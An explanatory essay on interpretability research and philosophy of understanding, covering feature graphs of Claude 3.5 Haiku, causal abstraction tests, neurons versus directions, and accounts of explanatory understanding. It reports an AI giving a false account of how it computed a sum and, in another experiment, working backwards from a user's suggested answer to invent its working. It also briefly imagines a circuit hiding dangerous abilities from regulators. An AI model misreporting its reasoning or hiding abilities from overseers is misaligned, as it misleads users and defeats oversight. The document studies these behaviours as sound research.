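*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a second network, the replacement model, which imitates parts of Haiku using 30 million artificial units called features. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many are easy to label. For a given question, the researchers drew a graph showing which features influenced which others.

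Researchers found two main paths in the model when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, because features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit exactly, because a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

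The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that aren't about sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature's label is correct, because the feature worked as expected in a different setting.

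The explanation is still much less complete than the one for the addition network. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the researchers did not explain what determines which words the original attends to. Because the features belong to the replacement model, the explanation counts as ontic only if experiments on the original confirm that it contains something corresponding to them.

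Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers can find a mechanism and confirm that it causes a behaviour without being able to control that behaviour reliably.

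### Which questions are philosophical

Experiments can test whether replacing a feature changes the predicted year, but what it takes for the feature to stand for "6 plus 9" is partly a philosophical question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often make philosophical assumptions without examining them. They discuss three open problems: how to divide a network into parts, what its features are, and how to detect deception from a model's internals.

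Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. Many researchers instead look for the one true way to divide a network, and treat it as a problem when one setting of their tools gives a few broad features and another splits them into many narrow ones. The recommendation fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the best explanation depends on people's concepts and goals, but seems to conflict with their idea of a single ur-explanation. The recommendation and the ur-explanation are compatible if the ur-explanation is the full series of steps in the network, which researchers can summarise in several ways. Some summaries would still be false, such as one in which the addition network carries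 digits.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. It can mean something in the network, such as a curve-detecting unit, or something in the world, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. The *Polymer* experiment illustrates the last condition, since the researchers made the model treat 6 and 9 as 9 and 9.

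Deception also raises ethical questions. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis and sends the user to emergency care. Engineers should probably remove only the first, but they could not tell that from the mechanisms alone.

Williams and colleagues accept that researchers can sometimes do this philosophy themselves, but give examples where philosophers helped to improve an experiment. In one, two researchers claimed in 2023 to have found a language model's beliefs by detecting from its internal activity whether statements were true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such detectors generalised badly, and argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it. Later researchers collected better data and tested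 whether changing the state changed the model's output.

### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, which is taught in schools, gives the right answer but does not match the two paths the researchers had found. When they examined the model's activity again in this longer conversation, they saw that the same features were active.

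They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, most of them written by people about how people add. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method.

One sum in one model cannot show how often such accounts are wrong. Claude also gave its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer. When a model writes out its working first, later steps can depend on what it has written. Even then, the working may mislead. In another experiment, the model was asked to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When it was asked for the square root of 64 instead, it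 gave 8 whatever the user suggested.

An accurate account would not prove that a model can observe its own processing. If Claude did add by carrying digits, it could still have learned to describe that method from books. Williams and colleagues therefore distinguish accurate self-reports from privileged access, a more direct way of knowing about oneself than others have. Researchers have tested for privileged access by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does.

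In other experiments, Anthropic researchers altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that the results show a model can detect that something has changed, but not that it has direct access to what the change was. A model would need that kind of direct access to report correctly how it added 36 and 59 without relying on what it had read.

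## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but this explanation was not faithful, because it did not match what caused the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of faithfulness explanatory. They distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network lead to the same outputs, as they do for this sum. Researchers can measure behavioural faithfulness by comparing outputs, but they have to interfere with the network to find out whether the steps match.

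### Changing the part that an explanation names

The standard test of an explanation is to change the part it names and see whether the output changes as predicted. Being able to read information from the part is not enough, because the network may not use that information. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the staircase network, which copies the first switch and connects to the output with a weight of 0. We can tell from this unit whether the first switch is up, but forcing the unit on or off does not change the output, which shows that the network does not use it.

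Researchers change parts of a network in two main ways. In ablation, they remove a part, for example by setting its output to zero. In patching, they replace its output with the value it had when the network ran on a different input. Patching is usually more informative because researchers must use the explanation to predict a particular new answer, not just that the network will perform worse.

Ablation can mislead even when every result is accurate. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers that engineers already understood. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed the transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the three games from starting. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game depends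 on a particular transistor because of the instructions in its program. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them represents brightness.

Researchers use similar methods on neural networks when they remove units or look for the inputs that activate a unit most. The study shows that such methods can give correct results that suggest the wrong job for a part, but not that they must fail on networks. Three games are a very small sample of what a chip can do, and testing more programs would soon have ruled out the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor. Network researchers can usually test thousands of inputs. Still, the study is a good reason to try a method on a system whose workings are known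 before relying on it elsewhere.

It also helps to try a method on a system where there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the usual analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods, including some causal ones, also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

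### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a whole algorithm at once. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it formally. For the staircase network, it works like this:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables. For "or, but not both", A is 1 if at least one switch is up, B is 1 if both are up, and the answer is 1 if A is 1 and B is 0.
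2. Map parts of the network to the variables, in this case h₁ to A and h₂ to B.
3. Run the network on a source input, such as (0, 1), and record h₁, which is 1.
4. Run it on a base input, such as (0, 0), but give h₁ the recorded value. Now h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. With A = 1 and B = 0, its answer is also 1, so the two agree.

The proportion of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

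A different algorithm for the exclusive or might check whether only the first switch is up, check whether only the second is up, and answer 1 if either is true. It gives the right answer for every input. The table shows a test of this algorithm that maps h₁ to "only the first" and uses (0, 0) as the base input.

| Source input | h₁ from source | Network's output after the swap | "Or, but not both" | "Only the first, or only the second" |
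|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, "or, but not both" matches the network every time, while the other algorithm matches it 10 times, an accuracy of 0.625. No other mapping to the hidden layer would make the other algorithm fit perfectly, because that layer does not encode which switch is up.

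A swap can also produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It notes that patching relies on the assumption that the swap does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Suppose unit w carries the answer in a network, unit u copies the answer but affects nothing, and unit v is 0 on every input. The output comes on if v + w ≥ 0.5. A researcher thinks that the sum u + v carries the answer. All three units are 0 for the base input, while u and w are 1 for the source. To give the base run the source's sum, the researcher raises u and v by 0.5 each. Now v + w = 0.5, so the output comes on as predicted, but only because the swap activated v, which has no effect when the network runs normally.

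### Many explanations that pass

More than one explanation can pass these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that learned the exclusive-or function with two hidden layers of three units each.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that could compute the exclusive or on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, but a unit could often be read as more than one gate. If a unit outputs 0.1 when no switch is up, 0.5 when one is up and 0.9 when both are, it is an "or" if 0.5 counts as on and an "and" if 0.5 counts as off. They accepted any set of interpretations that was consistent from one layer to the next, and found an average of 535.8 such sets per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

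They also worked in the opposite direction, and started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that matched the algorithms' variables when values were swapped. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

Several explanations of the same network can be compatible. "Count the 1s" and "or, but not both" both fit the staircase network because they describe the same steps at different levels of detail. But most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found were incompatible. They were answers to the same question at the same level of detail, but they involved different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

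The researchers repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

The counts of interpretations make the problem look worse than it is for researchers who test their explanations by intervening, because those interpretations only had to be consistent with the network's activity, whereas the mappings also had to pass the swap test. These networks also had many more units than their tasks required. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do a huge number of tasks with the same units, so it may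 have fewer rival explanations. But nobody has shown this, and the final layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, still contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In large networks, many units may represent a single variable. Researchers therefore often use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activity into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, like a rotation of the axes of a graph, and a computer searches for the map that gives the best agreement with the algorithm.

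The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. Two important ones are that a layer's activity is different for every input and that some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output. The first lets a complicated enough map recover the input from the activity and give the algorithm's variables the right values. The second lets it convert the swapped values into activity that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the algorithm itself, like a lookup table. The proof does not apply to the staircase network, where two inputs produce the same hidden activity, but Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks rarely lose information this way.

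The proof covers only networks that solve the task, so the researchers tested some that do not. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. If the sentence ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out which of the two is giving and names the other. With a flexible nonlinear map, even untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly, although their weights were random and they could not do the task.

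Flexible maps did not always work. In another task, one of three algorithms agreed with the network only about half the time under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps being too small. In the Pythia experiments, a map trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. This suggests that such maps fit particular cases and do not capture how a model treats names in general.

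### Ways to choose between explanations

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their agreement was close to perfect only after full training, and it roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. A good test should behave this way, but this one assumes that networks represent concepts linearly. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives evidence against that assumption. He trained a single vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to a model's activity, and it steered the model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. If each direction stood for one concept, applying the vector more strongly should only have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt accepts that linear methods often work well, but warns against treating the hypothesis behind them as true.

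Requiring an explanation to be simple helps less than one might expect. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the smallest circuit, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Another approach defines a single correct explanation in advance. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a version from computational mechanics that groups a system's past states if they lead to the same predictions about its future. The coarsest such grouping is the explanation. This suits systems that run over time, but for the staircase network it would put (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one group and the other two inputs in another. That grouping is unique, but it only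 restates the output and leaves out the steps that produce it.

Testing maps and explanations on new inputs is more promising. It revealed the maps that failed on new names, and it doesn't require assuming anything about how a network represents concepts. But it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about everything researchers try.

People can also accept several explanations and choose among them by purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. They also recount a dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and others warned that swaps could activate dormant pathways, and Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network.

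That reply is reasonable if someone only wants control. In the example with u, v and w, they can turn the output on by changing u + v. But to stop the network from giving its usual answer, they would have to change w, and the faulty explanation would lead them to the wrong unit. So explanations that are equally good for one purpose can differ in how useful they are for another.

### Neurons or directions

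An explanation also depends on how researchers divide the network into parts. The hidden layer of the staircase network produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂. We could also describe this activity by their sum, which equals the number of switches that are up, and their difference, which determines the output. The sum and the difference each correspond to a direction in the network's activity, meaning a fixed combination of the units' outputs. Both descriptions are accurate and easy to read. In large networks, most researchers have believed that directions are readable but single units, usually called neurons, are not.

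Anthropic (2023) put this view plainly, stating that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In one famous example, a neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as

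(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. A later unit can detect the first concept by multiplying the two neurons' activities by 1 and 0 and adding the results, which gives 1 when that concept is present and −½ when either of the others is. If the unit sets negative results to zero, it responds only to the first concept. The network can therefore distinguish the concepts as long as they rarely occur together, even though the first neuron helps represent all three.

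To recover such directions, researchers train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-describe a model's activity using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. The new description can lose a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made the model perform as if it had been trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

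*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable when Cammarata worked on it with Olah. After the network's design was improved, with its size and training data unchanged, he found 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he considers each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise as a neuron's job expands during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

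Older estimates were far lower. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a 2023 study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure the change in any one of them. Cammarata also says the 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

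In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

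In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text seldom contains anything close to the concept described. In a harder test, the researchers removed neurons and used the descriptions to simulate their strong activity, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

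*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. These results weaken the claim that little of a model is active at once, but they don't test whether each neuron has one job. The author plans to test that next.

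*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using sparse autoencoders. A follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model, but usually worse than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text.

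Recent evidence makes it hard to maintain that neurons in general are unreadable mixtures, though it does not show that they are the only real parts. These studies concern the hidden units inside a transformer's layers, but the layers communicate by adding their results to a shared running total called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in that stream but not in the neurons, because too much overlap in both would create too much noise. If so, researchers might study neurons to learn what each layer computes and directions in the stream to learn what it passes on.

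Descriptions of a neuron's "one main job" also need limits, just as alignment maps do, because a broad enough description will fit any neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars has one job if that job is described as detecting "things with a face". A description is more convincing when it predicts how the neuron behaves in cases that weren't used to write it, as in the tests by Tigges and colleagues.

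### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations fit the experimental results, scientists often prefer the one with the best general qualities. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes such a case for neural networks, in which two research groups studied the same model and proposed mechanisms that could not both be right. The paper recommends choosing between such explanations by their explanatory virtues, which it defines as qualities that reliably indicate truth. A quality that only makes an explanation easier to use does not count as a virtue in this sense.

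Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be falsifiable. They also value precision, meaning that an explanation's predictions rule out most possibilities. Neither quality alone is evidence that an explanation is true. For example, "The staircase lamp is always on" is precise and falsifiable, but it is false if the lamp is off half the time. However, a successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when the prediction is precise. Suppose one explanation gives each observed result a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.5. Each result then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and ten results multiply them by about 357. Precision and falsifiability therefore help people find the truth if they carry out the tests.

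Unification is the ability to connect separate observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it as the expected value of

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

where E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. Suppose E holds that two units both copy the same switch, which is up half the time. Each unit then has a probability of ½ of being on, and the probability that both are on is also ½. For that result, the formula gives log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, and it gives the same when both are off. An explanation that treats the units as unrelated scores 0. If the units really do share a cause, the higher score reflects something true. But a network can handle similar cases by separate mechanisms, and then the more unified explanation is false.

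Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the length of a description depends on which words are available. For example, "exclusive or" is shorter than "or, but not both" only because logicians have a name for the function.

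A simpler explanation is more likely to be true only if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. There is some reason to expect this, since a penalty on large weights favoured the circular method in the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. But while that network was still memorising pairs of numbers, addition on a circle would have been a simpler explanation that was wrong. Claude's explanation of its own addition, that it carries the 1, was also simple. It covered every sum and made precise, falsifiable predictions about the steps, so it was easy to test, but the test showed that it was wrong.

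Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small change to the explanation would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. This rules out explanations that people can patch whenever a prediction fails. An unrestricted nonlinear alignment map fails this standard badly, because a researcher who had matched one algorithm to a network could adjust the map to fit a different algorithm equally well.

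## What understanding is, and whether an opaque network can provide it

Understanding is something a person has or lacks, whereas a correct explanation can exist in a book that nobody has read. Philosophers say a person has explanatory understanding when they grasp why something happens well enough to answer new questions about what would happen if things were different. Objectual understanding is looser. It requires grasping how the parts of a subject connect, even if some of the connections, such as bare correlations, explain nothing.

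Scientists sometimes want to understand a network itself, but more often they want to use one to understand a disease or the weather. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can do this with a network that nobody understands.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) draws on Alison Hills's account, in which understanding why p is true, where q is the reason, requires six abilities. The person must be able to follow an explanation of p, give it in their own words, infer p from q, and name q as the reason for p. They must also be able to do the last two in a similar case, where q′ is the reason for p′.

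Suppose a visitor has memorized the correct explanation that the staircase lamp is on because exactly one of its two switches is up. Someone who understands this explanation can also work out that flipping either switch would turn the lamp off, and that if the lamp is off, both switches must be up or both down.

People can predict or control something without understanding it. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm, but it does not explain the storm, and holding the needle still would not prevent it. Eighteenth-century sailors prevented scurvy with lemon juice although nobody knew about vitamin C. People can also understand things they cannot control, such as eclipses.

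### An oracle that gives no reasons

Suppose a harbour master has an oracle that answers every question about the tides correctly, but only with a number or a yes or no. She can use it to predict the tides and keep ships off the sandbanks, but she doesn't know why the sea usually rises twice a day.

She can answer questions about what would happen if things were different, but only by asking. If she asks how high the tide would be without the moon, she learns that it would be much lower. Scientists can similarly run a neural network on any input they like, but Beisbart denies that this shows they understand. The ability belongs to the person and the machine together, and the question is whether the person understands. Her answers also don't rest on an explanation, because she has none.

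The oracle can still help her find an explanation. After enough questions, she may notice that the tides depend on the moon's position and mass. She may then work out that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on its centre, and less hard on the far side, so the sea bulges on both sides and the earth turns through both bulges each day. The oracle's answers give her evidence and could confirm this explanation, but she has to think of it herself.

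### Whether understanding must be literally true

Her explanation is not literally true, because it treats the earth as completely covered by a deep ocean. Continents get in the way of the bulges, so high water in many ports comes hours before or after the moon is highest. Scientists call such a deliberate falsehood in a model an idealisation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both false assumptions. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation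 does. Someone who knows the law and roughly where it fails understands something real about gases.

Some idealisations are more extreme. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not, which is puzzling if natural selection favours the selfish. Biologists have modelled this as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, so the long-run benefit of returning favours becomes visible.

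Most philosophers who write about understanding accept that idealised models can provide it, though they disagree about how much truth understanding requires. Beisbart excludes only explanations that are false or fail to fit the evidence in every respect. A reasonable condition is that the falsehoods must not lead to wrong answers to the questions people are asking.

Fleisher uses this agreement to defend methods such as LIME, whose simple linear models critics dismiss as rationalisations. Fleisher states the critics' argument like this:

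1. The simple model computes a different function from the network.
2. It does not always give the same answers as the network.
3. A model with both faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose a lender's network in effect multiplies income by savings, in suitable units, though nobody knows this. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 6. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and fits a weighted sum in which the copies closest to the original count most. The result would be roughly

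score ≈ 2 × income + 3 × savings − 6

For an income of 3.1 and savings of 2.1, the formula gives 6.5 and the network gives 6.51. For an income of 6 and savings of 4, the formula gives 18 and the network gives 24. The formula misdescribes the network's procedure and is inaccurate for applicants whose figures are far from this applicant's. But it correctly shows that a small rise in savings would help this applicant more than an equal rise in income.

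Fleisher therefore grants that LIME has both faults but rejects premise 3, because the gas law has the same faults. In both cases the falsehoods make the model simple enough to use and direct attention to the causes that matter for the question. For instance, the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which indicates to the user that this attraction makes little difference.

This reply refutes the claim that such methods can never provide understanding, but it does not show which of their results do. Like an idealisation, Claude's account of carrying the 1 was simple and false, but it did not idealise how Claude adds, because the pattern it described was not in the network. Physicists have tested where the gas law holds, but different methods of explaining AI often disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision, and Fleisher concedes that successful uses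 of them may currently be rare.

### Sullivan on link uncertainty

LIME's formula is a model of a network, and a network can itself be a model of a disease. If doctors do not understand the network, it may seem that they cannot use it to understand the disease. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this does not follow:

1. People can use a model to understand something without knowing how the model carries out its steps.
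2. Ignorance of a model prevents this only if people know nothing except its inputs and outputs, and the makers of deep networks know more than that.
3. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects them to what they model.
4. Therefore, what mainly limits understanding is a lack of such evidence, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, and not the complexity of the network.

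Sullivan supports premise 1 with the example of factorials. A program can calculate 4! by writing out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and then multiplying, or by keeping a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which method the computer follows.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a board, is a more interesting example. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays only if at least three match it. After several rounds the board is segregated. This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why a real city is segregated requires a how-actually explanation. For that, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences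 influence where they move, which they could not get by tracking individual coins more closely. Some limited evidence came in the early 1990s.

On premise 2, Sullivan points out that engineers know how they trained and tested a network. They can also make saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output.

The evidence for premise 3 is a comparison of three networks. The first distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for white patients, since it trained mostly on images of white skin. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for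 diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little about a patient's risk. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease.

The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified the gay man in a pair of men 91 per cent of the time, and the lesbian in a pair of women 83 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. According to Sullivan, it provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from, although it is no more opaque than the melanoma network.

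### The objection of Räz and Beisbart

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that link uncertainty matters, but reject the claim that opacity is unimportant. The three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot support that claim.

They also reject the comparison with factorials. The climate scientist knows what a factorial is and lacks only the details of how the computer calculates it, but nobody has a short description of the function a network computes. Saliency maps do not provide one, since each map concerns one image and may not hold even for similar ones. Some widely used methods also produce much the same map after researchers scramble the network's weights.

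Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that Sullivan's conclusion holds only for a weak sense of understanding. They accept that people can gain some objectual understanding from networks, which can predict accurately, show that something is possible and suggest what to investigate. But explanatory understanding requires something close to a how-actually explanation. Sullivan says Deep Patient can be used to answer how it is possible to predict so many diseases from medical records, but that question is about prediction, not why anyone falls ill.

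A defender of Sullivan could reply that if a network relies on the wrong features, this is a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network relies on means learning about the network. Link uncertainty and ignorance about the network are therefore not independent. Deep Patient supports their answer, because researchers have to learn whether the network responds to symptoms or to doctors' decisions before they can judge how it is linked to disease.

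This is compatible with part of Sullivan's view. In Boge's terms, scientists need to know what a network has learned, but they may not need to know how its weights compute it. For example, a doctor who knows that a network relies on a mole's irregular border can ignore the calculations the network uses to detect it.

### Beisbart's conditions

In 2025 Beisbart asked what it would take for a single prediction to provide explanatory understanding. A scientist has trained a network, run it and learned that p will happen. According to Beisbart, the scientist understands why p happens only if five conditions hold:

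- The network contains an explanation of p, meaning an argument that leads to p, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out what is irrelevant.
- The explanation is correct, or at least fits the evidence in central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can use it to draw further conclusions.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to networks that Jonathan Weyn and others trained in 2021 to forecast temperature and three other quantities across the globe, using almost no meteorology. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physical model, and later networks have beaten such models. If one of these networks predicts a storm, the prediction rests on two premises: the measurements are correct, and the weather depends on them in the way described by the function f that the network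 computes. The second premise might contain a law or a mechanism, but the scientist can't tell. The scientist therefore doesn't have an explanation, so they can't accept, use or justify one, as the other conditions require.

A physical simulation of the weather is also opaque in Humphreys's sense, but its programmers built it on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so they know it contains part of an explanation. Beisbart concludes that the obstacle with a network is instead that scientists lack a description of what it does in terms of the weather. He adds that low link uncertainty would not provide this description, since scientists may have strong evidence that a network tracks correlations reliably without knowing whether it contains an explanation.

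Researchers have sometimes found an explanation inside a network. Pablo Lemos and others trained a network on the orbits of the planets, then searched for a short formula that matched its internal values, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

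Scientists can learn more from many runs of a network than from one. If they change one input and the prediction changes, they may have found a cause. Beisbart accepts this, but warns that the input may be a proxy for a cause missing from the data. For example, a network that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales will predict more drownings if they raise the sales figure, because both go up in hot weather. To rule out such mistakes, scientists must already know a good deal about the right explanation.

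His conditions are strict, and few scientists would stop after a single prediction. He grants that networks can contribute to understanding in other ways, but explains why an accurate forecast does not do so by itself, even when scientists have every reason to believe it.

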